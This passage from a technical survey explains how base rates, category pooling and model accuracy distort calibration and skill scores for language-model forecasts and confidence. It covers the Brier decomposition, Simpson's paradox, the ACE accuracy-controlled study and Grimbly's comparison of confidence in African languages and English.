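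The study's overall results give slightly different Brier scores for Opus 4.6, 0.211 and 0.192, perhaps because the decomposition used bins. With these figures, the skill score would rise from 0.09 to 0.11 instead of falling, but the fall in UNC would still account for nearly all of the 0.019 improvement in the Brier score.

A change in the base rate can also hide how much skill a forecaster has lost. In *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts*, Area, Moreno-Sandoval and Porta-Zamorano (2026) used a statistical model to forecast whether a new word would appear in a community's texts in a given year. They tested the model on simulated data, some of which followed its assumptions and some of which did not.

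| | Base rate | Brier score | REL | RES | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold | 0.902 | 0.067 | 0.00009 | 0.0207 | 0.240 |
| Assumptions fail | 0.843 | 0.115 | 0.00031 | 0.0175 | 0.133 |

The Brier score worsened by 0.048, and the uncertainty term (UNC) accounts for 0.044 of that. Calibration was excellent in both cases. But the skill score nearly halved, because resolution fell even though the less predictable events left more room for it. Area and colleagues point out that the loss of calibration looks larger in the raw scores than it was, while the loss of information looks smaller.

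### Comparing scores across categories

Li and colleagues compared each model with a constant forecast equal to the base rate of the newer events. The skill scores in the last column follow from their figures.

| Model | Brier score | Constant forecast | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.15 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.14 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.13 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.11 |
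| Qwen 32B | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 | −0.08 |

All four Claude models did significantly better than the constant forecast, Qwen 7B did significantly worse, and Qwen 32B was too close to call.

Li and colleagues conclude that the question category matters far more to the score than the choice among these Claude models. Opus 4.1, for example, scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports. Among categories with at least 20 questions, each model's best and worst category scores differed by 0.067 to 0.125, while two Claude models differed by at most 0.009 on the same questions.

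The study does not give the base rate of each category, so we can't tell from these gaps where a model forecasts well. Sonnet 4.5 had its best score, 0.126, on weather. If 15% of the weather events happened, a constant forecast of 15% would have scored about the same. Differences between models within a category are easier to interpret because the models faced the same events. On the 115 weather questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 and Qwen 7B scored 0.210, a difference the base rate cannot explain.

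*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) also compares categories without giving each one its own baseline. Four models answered 25 questions in each of six categories. GPT-5 scored 0.14 on geopolitics and 0.28 on sports, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.12 and 0.28. Both models answered 84% of the geopolitics questions correctly. This might reflect good knowledge of geopolitics, or only that most of the proposed events did not happen, as is common with questions about treaties and invasions.

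The results for a third model, GPT-4.1, have a more basic problem. It answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had been on the same side of 50% as its answers, the squared error would have been at most 0.25 for each right answer and 1 for each wrong one, so the score could not have been above 0.34. The prompt required a "yes" or "no" and a confidence, and the model probably sometimes gave its confidence in "no" where the scoring required the probability of "yes".

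### How pooling creates skill

Comparing a model with one base rate for the whole set doesn't solve the problem if the set mixes categories with different rates. Hamill and Juras show this with an imaginary planet with two islands and no useful weather forecasting. Temperatures vary randomly around an average of +α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. The event being forecast is a temperature above zero.

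The researchers simulated 40,000 days for each island and each value of α. Each day's forecast was a set of 100 random draws from the island's own climate, unrelated to that day's weather. The forecast probability of the event was the share of draws above zero. The forecasts contained no information beyond the local climate, so the researchers expected a skill score of zero. When they pooled the islands and calculated skill in the usual way, it was positive and rose with α.

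The expected values are easy to work out for a forecaster who states each island's exact rate. Using 100 random draws instead of the exact rate lowers the skill score by at most 0.01.

| α | Event rate on the two islands | Pooled skill score | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 69% and 31% | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 84% and 16% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 98% and 2% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

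The pooled base rate is 50% in every row, so the baseline forecast is 50% on both islands. As the two climates grow more different, that forecast becomes less accurate for each island, and the forecaster gets more credit for knowing which island it is on. The AUROC rises for the same reason, since most positive cases come from the warm island and most negative ones from the cold island.

The same effect occurs in sets of forecasting questions, as in the earlier mix of 10% and 90% events. Suppose instead that a set has equal numbers of questions about category X events, which happen 5% of the time, and category Y events, which happen 50% of the time. A forecaster who knows only these rates gives a probability of 0.05 for every X question and 0.5 for every Y question.

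Brier score = (0.0475 + 0.25)/2 = 0.149

pooled base rate = (0.05 + 0.5)/2 = 0.275

UNC = 0.275 × 0.725 = 0.199

skill score = 1 − 0.149/0.199 = 0.25

The pooled AUROC is 0.78, but the forecaster gives every question in a category the same probability, so within each category its skill score is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5.

The 0.25 comes entirely from the difference between the rates. In general, the UNC of a pooled set is the average UNC of its categories (here 0.149) plus the variance of their base rates (here 0.051). A forecaster who knows only the category rates improves on the pooled baseline by exactly that variance. Dividing it by the pooled UNC of 0.199 gives 0.25.

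Real weather forecasts show the effect too. Hamill and Juras scored forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the United States for every January and February from 1979 to 2003. They used the equitable threat score, a measure for yes-or-no forecasts that should be 0 for random forecasts and 1 for perfect ones. The score was about 0.42 when they put all locations into one table, but about 0.28 when they sorted the locations into six groups by how often it rained that much and averaged the groups' scores.

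### Simpson's paradox

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics*, call the inflated scores an example of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups of data changes or reverses a pattern found within them. Harbord (2015), in *Spurious skill?*, reserves the term for cases in which combining groups reverses the sign of a measure. Statisticians have known since 1903 that combining groups can change a measure's size, an effect now called non-collapsibility. By Harbord's definition, the two islands are not an example of Simpson's paradox, because combining them moves skill from zero to positive.

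With a small change to the two categories, pooling them reverses the sign of the skill score. Suppose a forecaster states 0.15 for X events and 0.6 for Y events, 10 points too high in both cases. Its skill score is −0.21 within X and −0.04 within Y, so in each category it does worse than always forecasting that category's base rate. When the categories are pooled, its score is +0.20, which appears to show considerable skill.

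Model rankings can also reverse if the models answered different questions. Suppose Model A has a Brier score of 0.22 on Y questions and 0.04 on X questions, while Model B scores 0.25 and 0.0475, no better than if it had forecast the base rate in each category. A is better in both categories. But if 80% of A's questions come from Y and 80% of B's come from X, A's overall score is 0.184 and B's is 0.088, so B ranks higher. Giving both models the same questions prevents this reversal. Otherwise, analysts have to adjust for difficulty or reweight the results to a common mix.

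### Baselines for each category

The usual remedy is to compare each forecast with the base rate of its own category. Hamill and Juras describe two ways to do this. One averages the baseline's Brier scores over all categories, then calculates a single skill score. The other calculates a skill score for each category, then averages those. Both give zero to a forecaster who predicts only each category's base rate, but they can rank other forecasters differently. The three forecasters in Paleka and colleagues' example, which has equal numbers of 5% and 50% events, illustrate this.

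| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill against pooled rate | Skill from totals | Average of category skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the two rates | 0.149 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0.125 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Better on coin flips | 0.099 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The forecaster who improved on coin flips ranks higher if the analyst uses total scores, but averaging the skill scores across categories favors the forecaster who was perfect on rare events.

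*Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification* (Richling, Grieger and Rust, 2025) shows that an overall skill score is a weighted sum of the category skill scores. Each category's weight is its share of the questions multiplied by the ratio of its baseline score to the overall baseline score. If half the questions are rare events with a baseline score of 0.0475 and half are coin flips with a baseline score of 0.25, the rare events get a weight of 0.16 and the coin flips 0.84. In one of the paper's examples, the baseline's error was about ten times larger in one half of the data than in the other. Raising skill from 0.15 to 0.58 in the half with the smaller error lifted the overall score only from 0.09 to 0.13, while a similar improvement in the other half lifted it to 0.51.

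Averaging the category skills gives every question equal weight, but the average is unstable when categories are small and events are rare. If a category has 25 questions about events that each have a 5% chance of happening, there is a 28% chance that none happens. The observed base rate is then zero, so a constant forecast of zero is perfect, and the skill score is undefined because its divisor is zero.

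A baseline calculated from the test questions is also slightly too good, because it is fitted to the outcomes it predicts. With 25 questions, a forecaster who always predicts the true rate will score about 4% worse on average than one who always predicts the observed rate. Hamill and Juras therefore recommend estimating base rates from a long independent record if one exists, and otherwise from data left out of the test. Lee and colleagues similarly take the rate for each question from matching questions in other simulated worlds.

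Analysts can also choose events that are equally likely everywhere. A weather service can ask whether the temperature will be above the local median, which has a base rate of 50% in every location. A forecasting benchmark could do the same with stock prices or rainfall totals, but not with questions such as whether a president will resign. Whichever method analysts choose, Hamill and Juras advise them to first score a forecast that states only the base rates and check that its skill is zero.

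### When does knowing the rate count as skill?

In slides on the same work, Hamill and Juras argue that one shouldn't calculate a pooled skill score, because it counts differences in climate as forecasting ability. They are answering the objection that pooling only redefines the baseline, so the score is correct relative to the combined climate. They accept that one can calculate it this way. Pooling also makes real differences between forecasters harder to see. On the two islands with α = 2, a forecaster who knows only the climates scores 0.91, only 0.09 below a perfect forecaster.

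This argument is strong in meteorology, where anyone can look up how often it rains in a given place. Many questions for language models have no such record, so finding a suitable rate is part of forecasting. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting agents, instructs agents to establish the base rate of similar events before considering the specifics. Scoring a model against a category-level baseline would give it no credit for estimating that rate well.

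Lee and colleagues' results suggest that knowing how often events occurred in other games can improve forecasts considerably. On events of intermediate probability in the strategy game, no model beat a baseline that used those rates. The baseline had a correlation of 0.47 with the true probabilities, compared with 0.27 for the best model. However, the models had seen a report on only one game, so the baseline used information they lacked.

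An example from Hamill, Whitaker and Hagedorn, in *Exploring ensemble forecast calibration issues using reforecast data sets*, illustrates the disagreement. Half the forecasts are for a place where an event never happens, and half are for a place where it always happens. The forecaster gives 0% for the first and 100% for the second. Calibration and resolution are perfect, but the forecaster never beats a forecast based on the local climate, so Hamill, Whitaker and Hagedorn argue that its skill should be zero. The forecasts are useless to residents, who know their own climate, but very useful to a traveler who knows nothing about either place.

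The right baseline depends on what the user already knows. A trader with a table of how often each type of market resolves "yes" should only pay for a model that improves on the table. Someone who will ask a model about many kinds of events without looking up any rates benefits from the model's knowledge of those rates. Analysts also need to fix the categories before they see the results. Otherwise, they could keep dividing the set until each question was its own category, and the baseline would then equal the outcome every time, so no model could show skill relative to it.

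Reporting both baselines shows where an improvement could have come from. In the set with categories X and Y, a model with a Brier score of 0.13 improves on the pooled baseline by 0.069. Knowing the two category rates would have been enough to gain 0.051 of that, and the remaining 0.019 is the model's improvement over the category baseline (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). Its skill score is 0.35 against the pooled rate and 0.13 against the category rates.

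Li and his colleagues used only a pooled baseline, which the Claude models beat by 0.024 to 0.033. A forecaster who knew only each category's rate could have done as well if those rates had a standard deviation of 15 to 18 percentage points. Half of the newer questions were in a category called "other", which could contain types of question with very different rates. The published scores therefore don't show how much of the models' lead came from judging individual events and how much came from knowing which kinds of event tend to happen.

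## Why do more accurate models tend to show lower calibration error?

When a model reports confidence in its own answers, the base rate is its accuracy. A more accurate model can therefore get a lower ECE and Brier score even if its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### When confidence never changes

Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence q and gets a share a of its answers right. All the answers fall in one bin, with mean confidence q and accuracy a, so

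ECE = |a − q|

The squared error is (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one, so

Brier score = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q)

Now take two models that both state 0.9 for every answer. One is right 85% of the time and the other 60%.

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | REL | UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.0025 | 0.1275 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The second model's ECE is six times as high, although both models report confidence in the same way and neither model's confidence helps identify its wrong answers. Murphy's decomposition doesn't remove the effect of accuracy, because REL also depends on it. UNC accounts for 0.1125 of the 0.20 difference in Brier score, and REL accounts for the remaining 0.0875.

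More accurate models tend to look better calibrated because most models are overconfident, so higher accuracy brings them closer to their stated confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, the average stated confidence of 11 models was 88%, while their accuracy was 79%. Higher accuracy doesn't always help. If two models with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.85 both stated a confidence of 0.6 on every question, the less accurate one would have an ECE of zero and the other an ECE of 0.25. At a fixed stated confidence, the Brier score improves with accuracy only if that confidence is above 0.5.

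### When confidence varies

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to models that vary their confidence. They imagine two models that have the same distribution of confidence for right answers, with mean μ₁, and the same distribution for wrong answers, with mean μ₀. Only their accuracy differs. If every bin is overconfident, the ECE is just mean confidence minus accuracy:

ECE = aμ₁ + (1 − a)μ₀ − a = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

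For example, suppose both models assign a confidence of 0.95 to 80% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones, and 0.7 to the rest. Then μ₁ is 0.9, μ₀ is 0.8, and the ECE is 0.8 − 0.9a. The ECE is 0.035 for a model with 85% accuracy and 0.26 for one with 60% accuracy. Their Brier scores are 0.115 and 0.274. The AUROC, which does not depend on the share of right answers, is 0.70 for both.

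The formula also gives a rough check for published comparisons. If a model is at least as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, the factor 1 − μ₁ + μ₀ is at most 1, so under these assumptions each additional percentage point of accuracy lowers the ECE by at most 0.01. If the gap in ECE between two models is much larger than the gap in accuracy, something other than accuracy must have contributed.

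Yang and colleagues present this as a limiting case, since real models also differ in how they assign confidence. But confidence often follows accuracy only loosely. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* explains this as psychologists explain the same pattern in people: confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, and a change in difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence. An overconfident model's ECE therefore rises as its accuracy drops.

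After recalibration, a model with low accuracy can also have low calibration error. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), the language model Jais scored only about seven points above chance on Arabic questions. Rescaling its probabilities with a single fitted constant brought its confidence on almost every question close to its overall accuracy, which made its ECE small. Its AUROC was still only 0.58 to 0.60.

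### The ACE study

To find out how much accuracy affects real comparisons, Yang and colleagues developed a method called ACE (accuracy-controlled evaluation). They compared eight pairs of openly available models. Three pairs consisted of a small and a large model from the same family (Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion). The other five compared a model with itself, either with step-by-step "thinking" on and off (Qwen3 in three sizes) or with high and low reasoning effort (GPT-OSS in two sizes).

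The models answered questions from five datasets. FreshQA (600 questions) and TriviaQA (1,500) test factual knowledge. GPQA Diamond (198 expert-level science questions), the reasoning part of LiveBench (200) and three subjects from MMLU-Pro (2,841) require more reasoning. The researchers obtained confidence in three ways:

- For verbalized confidence, they showed the model its own response and asked for a number from 0 to 100.
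- For P(True), they asked whether the response was true or false and used the probability of the token for "true".
- For self-consistency, they ran each question ten times and used the share of runs that gave the same answer as the first.

Across the 40 combinations of model pair and dataset, the gap in accuracy correlated at −0.67 with the gap in ECE. The larger a model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other model's. The published 95% confidence interval of −0.81 to −0.45 is what you get if you treat the 40 points as independent. They come from only eight pairs of models, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The correlation also can't show how much of the lower ECE follows mechanically from higher accuracy, because more accurate models might also be better at assigning confidence.

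### Three adjusted comparisons

ACE therefore compares each pair again in three ways.

The instance-aligned view keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so the two models have the same accuracy on them. The analyst then recalculates the ECE and Brier score on these questions, and can look separately at those that both models got wrong, where high confidence is always a fault. This view discards the questions on which the models' outcomes differed. The outcomes matched on a median of 78% of questions, and never on fewer than 55%.

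The distribution-aligned view keeps every question but reweights the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other model's. If the accuracies are a_A and a_B, with a_A the higher, the weights for model A are

right answers: a_B / a_A

wrong answers: (1 − a_B) / (1 − a_A)

For the two models that always state 0.9, each right answer from the more accurate model gets a weight of 0.60/0.85 = 0.71 and each wrong one a weight of 0.40/0.15 = 2.67. Out of 100 answers, the 85 right ones now count as 60 and the 15 wrong ones as 40. The ECE becomes 0.30, the same as the other model's, so the apparent advantage disappears. The result depends heavily on those 15 wrong answers, and the reweighted sample is only about as informative as 67 unweighted answers. In the study, the median loss of information from reweighting was 10%, and the largest was 86%.

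The candidate-aligned view pools the two models' answers to each question and has both models judge every answer in the pool. The base rate, the share of pooled answers that are correct, is then the same for both models, as in event forecasting. However, each model now also judges the other's answers, and a model that knows more about the subject has an advantage as a judge. Models may also favor their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers that appeared to come from a user.

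Three of Yang and colleagues' comparisons show that the adjustments can have different effects. Each cell gives the ECE of verbalized confidence for the first model, then the second.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Unadjusted | Instance-aligned | Distribution-aligned | Candidate-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, TriviaQA | 41%, 72% | 0.328, 0.206 | 0.270, 0.276 | 0.328, 0.400 | 0.284, 0.186 |
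| Qwen3 8B without and with thinking, MMLU-Pro | 71%, 86% | 0.251, 0.126 | 0.114, 0.127 | 0.251, 0.261 | 0.191, 0.163 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, GPQA Diamond | 19%, 40% | 0.637, 0.455 | 0.648, 0.566 | 0.637, 0.504 | 0.549, 0.408 |

Without adjustment, the more accurate model has the lower ECE in every row. After reweighting, the large Qwen2.5 model is clearly worse than the small one, and thinking makes almost no difference to Qwen3. The large Llama model has the lower ECE in all three views, although its lead shrinks by more than half in the instance-aligned view.

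The Brier scores for the Qwen2.5 pair show that the reversal comes from the large model's higher accuracy. The large model's score was better by 0.107, but at equal accuracy it would have been worse by 0.075. Its higher accuracy therefore improved its score by 0.182.

### How often the better-calibrated model changed

Yang and colleagues call it a ranking reversal when the model with the better unadjusted score has the worse adjusted score. In comparisons of small and large models, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53% (eight of the 15 comparisons in a setting), depending on the confidence method, the score and the view. In comparisons of thinking and non-thinking, the highest rate was 65%, with self-consistency and pooled answers, and reweighting reversed 60% with verbalized confidence.

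These are the highest rates, and typical rates are lower. For ECE, the study has 120 combinations of pair, dataset and confidence method. The published breakdown implies that reweighting changed the winner in 51 of them, the instance-aligned view in 46 and the candidate-aligned view in 43. At least one of the three views changed the winner in 86 combinations (72%), but each combination had three chances to change.

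Many of the reversals are also fragile. In the Qwen2.5 comparison above, the instance-aligned ECEs differ by only 0.006. When the researchers randomly resampled the questions 2,000 times, 122 of the 265 reversals across both scores and all views held in at least 95% of the samples. Under a stricter test, which required both the unadjusted and adjusted gaps to differ clearly from zero, rankings reversed in 26% of the 120 cases for ECE and 38% for the Brier score. Accuracy therefore clearly reversed a good share of the rankings, though far fewer than 72%.

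In 79.2% of cases, the instance-aligned and distribution-aligned views agreed on whether the winner changed. Given how often each view reversed the ranking, they would have agreed about 52% of the time by chance. The candidate-aligned view often differed from the other two, and in 21% of cases it was the only one to change the winner. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution-aligned result by default, checking it against the instance-aligned one, and using the candidate-aligned view as a diagnostic.

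Reversals were much rarer when the models' accuracies differed by less than ten percentage points, but above that threshold they did not keep getting more common as the gap grew. They were also less common on MMLU-Pro. In half of the cases there, no view changed the winner, compared with 21% to 25% of cases on the other datasets.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only open models, did not examine whether the adjusted rankings help anyone decide when a model should abstain or hand over a question, and treated every answer in their main experiments as simply right or wrong. In a smaller test with partial credit, on instruction following and programming, Qwen2.5 72B again had the better unadjusted scores and the worse adjusted ones. These comparisons assume that matching outcomes makes them fair, which is open to dispute. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) warns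 that matching accuracy can hide a real gap.

### Is the higher calibration error an artifact?

The less accurate model's high ECE reflects real miscalibration, because the model states 90% confidence and is right only 60% of the time. An operator who lets it act alone whenever its confidence is above 0.75 would let it act every time, and 40% of its actions would be mistakes. The model with 85% accuracy would be safe to use under the same rule. Reweighting doesn't change this, so the unadjusted ECE is the right measure for anyone who has to use the stated probabilities as they are.

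A lower ECE does not show that a model is better at recognizing when it is wrong. Both models in the example are equally bad at this, since each gives 0.9 confidence to right and wrong answers alike. Treating the lower ECE as evidence of this skill also leads to bad predictions about harder questions. If the more accurate model gets only 60% of them right and still states 0.9, its ECE will rise to 0.30 too.

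| Question | Comparison to use |
|---|---|
| Can users take the stated probabilities at face value on questions like these? | Unadjusted ECE |
| Would one model still be better calibrated if both were right equally often? | Distribution-aligned ECE |
| Which model is more confident on questions that both got wrong? | Instance-aligned view |
| Which model judges the same set of answers better? | Candidate-aligned view |

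Even the unadjusted ECE matters only to users who see the probabilities. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people saw only the models' written explanations and tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

### Are larger and reasoning models better calibrated?

Several earlier studies compared models without adjusting for accuracy. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on programming questions and found that the weaker ones were more overconfident. The paper compares this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate their ability. But the weaker models would still have been more overconfident if all six had stated the same confidence.

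Reasoning models, which work through a long chain of steps before answering, have the same problem whenever the extra steps raise accuracy. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models that share a base but differ in later training. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts and found better calibration in 33 of 36 settings. The published results for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 Thinking, are identical to three decimals on every dataset, so one set may be a copying error. The rough check from earlier can be applied to both studies and to LifeEval, the life-expectancy test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*.

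| Ordinary and reasoning model | Questions | Change in accuracy | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B and R1-Distill (Zeng) | AIME mathematics | +0.560 | −0.512 |
| EXAONE 3.5 and EXAONE Deep (Yoon) | SuperGPQA mathematics | +0.228 | −0.131 |
| Qwen2.5 32B and R1-Distill (Yoon) | TriviaQA | +0.009 | −0.087 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 (Yoon) | NonambigQA | −0.070 | −0.037 |
| Six chat models and five reasoning models | LifeEval | +0.014 | −0.113 |
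| Qwen2.5 32B and R1-Distill (Zeng) | Factual questions both attempted | +0.001 | +0.049 |

In mathematics, the rise in accuracy is large enough to explain the whole fall in ECE. On AIME, a high-school competition, Qwen2.5 was right 9.7% of the time with an ECE of 0.752, so its average confidence was about 85%. If it had kept that confidence and reached R1-Distill's accuracy of 65.7%, its ECE would have been about 0.19, lower than R1-Distill's 0.240. R1-Distill did separate right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.70, but the fall in ECE is not evidence of that.

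Studies that vary the amount of reasoning fit the same explanation. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that deeper reasoning improved calibration whenever it raised accuracy, but calibration error grew once accuracy stopped rising on harder datasets. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets made calibration worse because accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high.

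Accuracy cannot fully explain the differences in ECE, however. Yoon and colleagues included the factual datasets TriviaQA and NonambigQA because reasoning adds little accuracy there. GLM-Z1 was less accurate than GLM-4 on NonambigQA but had a lower ECE. On LifeEval, the reasoning models were only 1.4 points more accurate, far too little to account for the difference in ECE. But the chat models in that test included several smaller and older ones, so reasoning may not be the cause either.

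The best evidence that reasoning itself affects calibration comes from experiments that change the reasoning but keep the model the same. Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill's reasoning on TriviaQA to remove the alternatives it had considered and the steps it had retracted, then had it answer again. Accuracy barely changed, from 72.7% to 73.1%, but the ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161. They also gave Qwen2.5 three examples of reasoning that included alternatives and retracted steps to imitate. Its accuracy stayed at 70.9%, while its ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.091.

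The two studies still disagree about factual questions. R1-Distill was better calibrated than Qwen2.5 in Yoon and colleagues' main test, but worse in Zeng and colleagues' test on questions that both models attempted. The studies used different datasets and had the models report confidence differently. Yoon and colleagues had them choose among ten verbal categories, such as "highly likely" for 0.8 to 0.9, while Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain number instead, R1-Distill's advantage in ECE on NonambigQA disappeared (0.380 against 0.374), and GLM-Z1 did clearly worse than GLM-4 (0.306 against 0.217). GLM-Z1's lower accuracy could explain most of its gap with GLM-4, so accuracy can also make a reasoning model look worse. In the same test, all four reasoning models had a higher AUROC than their non-reasoning counterparts.

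## Does matching models on accuracy or difficulty make the comparison fair?

An analyst can bring two models to the same accuracy by reweighting their answers, dropping some questions or giving the stronger model harder ones. Each method changes which answers count, and some distort the calibration the analyst wants to compare.

### Reweighting by outcome

Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.9 and another 100 a confidence of 0.6, and it gets 90 of the first group and 60 of the second right. Its accuracy is 0.75 and its ECE is 0. To compare it with a model that is right half the time, an analyst applies the distribution-aligned weights of Yang and colleagues. Each right answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.75 = 0.67, and each wrong answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.25 = 2.

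| Confidence | Right and wrong answers | After weighting | Share right after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 and 10 | 60 and 20 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 60 and 40 | 40 and 80 | 33% |

The first group now has 40% of the total weight and the second 60%, so

ECE = 0.4 × |0.75 − 0.9| + 0.6 × |0.33 − 0.6| = 0.22

The model was perfectly calibrated, and its answers and confidence are the same as before. But each wrong answer now counts three times as much as a right one, so 0.9 is no longer the correct confidence for the first group. In general, if right answers get the weight w₁ and wrong ones w₀, then

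odds of being right after weighting = (w₁/w₀) × odds before

Here the factor is 1/3, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1. Selecting on the outcome changes how often answers at a given confidence are correct. A model calibrated on its real answers will therefore look miscalibrated after any such reweighting, unless it only states confidences of 0 or 1.

The adjustment can also reverse a ranking. If the weaker model states 0.6 for every answer and is right half the time, its ECE is 0.10. The adjustment raises the calibrated model's ECE from 0 to 0.22 and leaves the weaker model's at 0.10, so the calibrated model now ranks below the weaker one. A reversal is therefore not enough to show that the original ranking was wrong.

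The instance-aligned view has the same weakness, because it keeps or drops a question depending on whether the models got it right. The distortion is greatest when only wrong answers are kept. A model that is right 90% of the time when it states 0.9 is wrong the other 10%, so even a calibrated model gives some wrong answers with high confidence. The calibrated model's 50 wrong answers have an average confidence of 0.66, which looks like severe overconfidence when those answers are judged alone.

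Yang and colleagues justify their weights by analogy with causal inference, treating correctness as a confounder. In a medical study, researchers might reweight patients by age because the treatment groups differ in age and the treatment can't change a patient's age. But correctness results from the model's own answer and is also part of the calibration score.

The method also assumes that if the model's accuracy changed, the distribution of confidence would stay the same among its right answers and among its wrong answers. This can be true. For example, if a disease becomes rarer but its symptoms stay the same, a doctor who doesn't know about the change won't change the probabilities they give to sick or healthy patients, and reweighting correctly predicts how miscalibrated the doctor becomes. But the assumption fails if a model's confidence follows the difficulty of the question, because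 harder questions will then lower its confidence even on the answers it gets right.

Selecting cases by their outcome is just as misleading for event forecasts. Lee and colleagues cite a 2017 finding by Lerch and others that scoring only the cases in which an extreme event happened rewards forecasters who overstate its probability. If an event has a 5% chance, someone who always says 50% has a squared error of 0.25 whenever it happens, while someone who says 5% has a squared error of 0.90. Over all cases, the expected squared error is still 0.25 for the person who says 50%, but only 0.0475 for the person who says 5%.

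The AUROC doesn't depend on the share of right answers, so reweighting by outcome leaves it unchanged. The difficulty of the questions does affect it, and is harder to adjust for.

### Confidence in African languages

In November 2026, Grimbly tested several adjustments by comparing the same models in different languages. Confidence is a worse guide to a model's errors in African languages than in English. The confidence signal itself may be weaker in those languages, or the questions may be harder for the model.

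The main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 multiple-choice questions in five subjects, professionally translated from English into 16 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. Grimbly tested ten open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families, and based the main results on seven of them. Grimbly gave each model every question four times with the options in different positions, so that any bias toward one letter would average out. A model's confidence was the probability it assigned to the letter it chose. Grimbly excluded three other models, built for African languages, because they did no better than chance even in English.

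The seven models were right 69% of the time in English and 35% in the African languages. The AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, a gap of 0.216 before rounding.

To adjust for difficulty, Grimbly scored each English question in two ways. One score is the share of 5,226 models from a public leaderboard that got the question wrong, none of them among the models in the study. The other comes from the errors of the other models in the study, leaving out the model under comparison. These scores allow several comparisons:

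- The hard-tail comparison starts with the hardest English question and adds easier ones until accuracy in English reaches the African level.
- Difficulty reweighting keeps every English question but gives hard ones more weight until the accuracies match.
- The equal-difficulty comparison sorts the questions into ten groups by their difficulty in English, calculates the AUROC for both sides within each group, and averages the groups.

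The table shows how far the English AUROC was above the African one. A negative number means that the African languages did better.

| English questions used | Difficulty from leaderboard models | Difficulty from other models in the study |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Harder half | 0.084 | 0.059 |
| Hard tail | −0.015 | −0.024 |
| Hard tail, with the same questions in both languages | 0.046 | 0.062 |
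| All, reweighted by difficulty | 0.001 | 0.048 |
| All, at equal English difficulty | 0.191 | 0.157 |

As a control, Grimbly discarded correct English answers at random until the accuracies matched. For all ten models, the gap was 0.219 before and 0.223 after, so the smaller share of correct answers in the African languages does not produce the gap by itself. The gap disappears only when the comparison uses different English questions.

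### What the adjusted gaps mean

Comparing African languages with only the hardest English questions almost removes the gap, because confidence is also a poor guide on those questions. The English AUROC is 0.54 on the hardest tenth, ranked by leaderboard score. Confidence in African languages is therefore about as informative as confidence on English questions that the models answer equally badly. But this comparison uses different questions for each side. Global facts, for example, make up 21% of the whole test but 37% of the English questions above one difficulty threshold. A small English lead remains when the same hard questions are used in all the languages.

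The calibration gap even changes sign. The African-language ECE is 0.19 higher than the English ECE on all questions, but 0.09 lower than the ECE on the English hard tail, because the hard tail contains many questions that the models answer confidently and wrongly in English.

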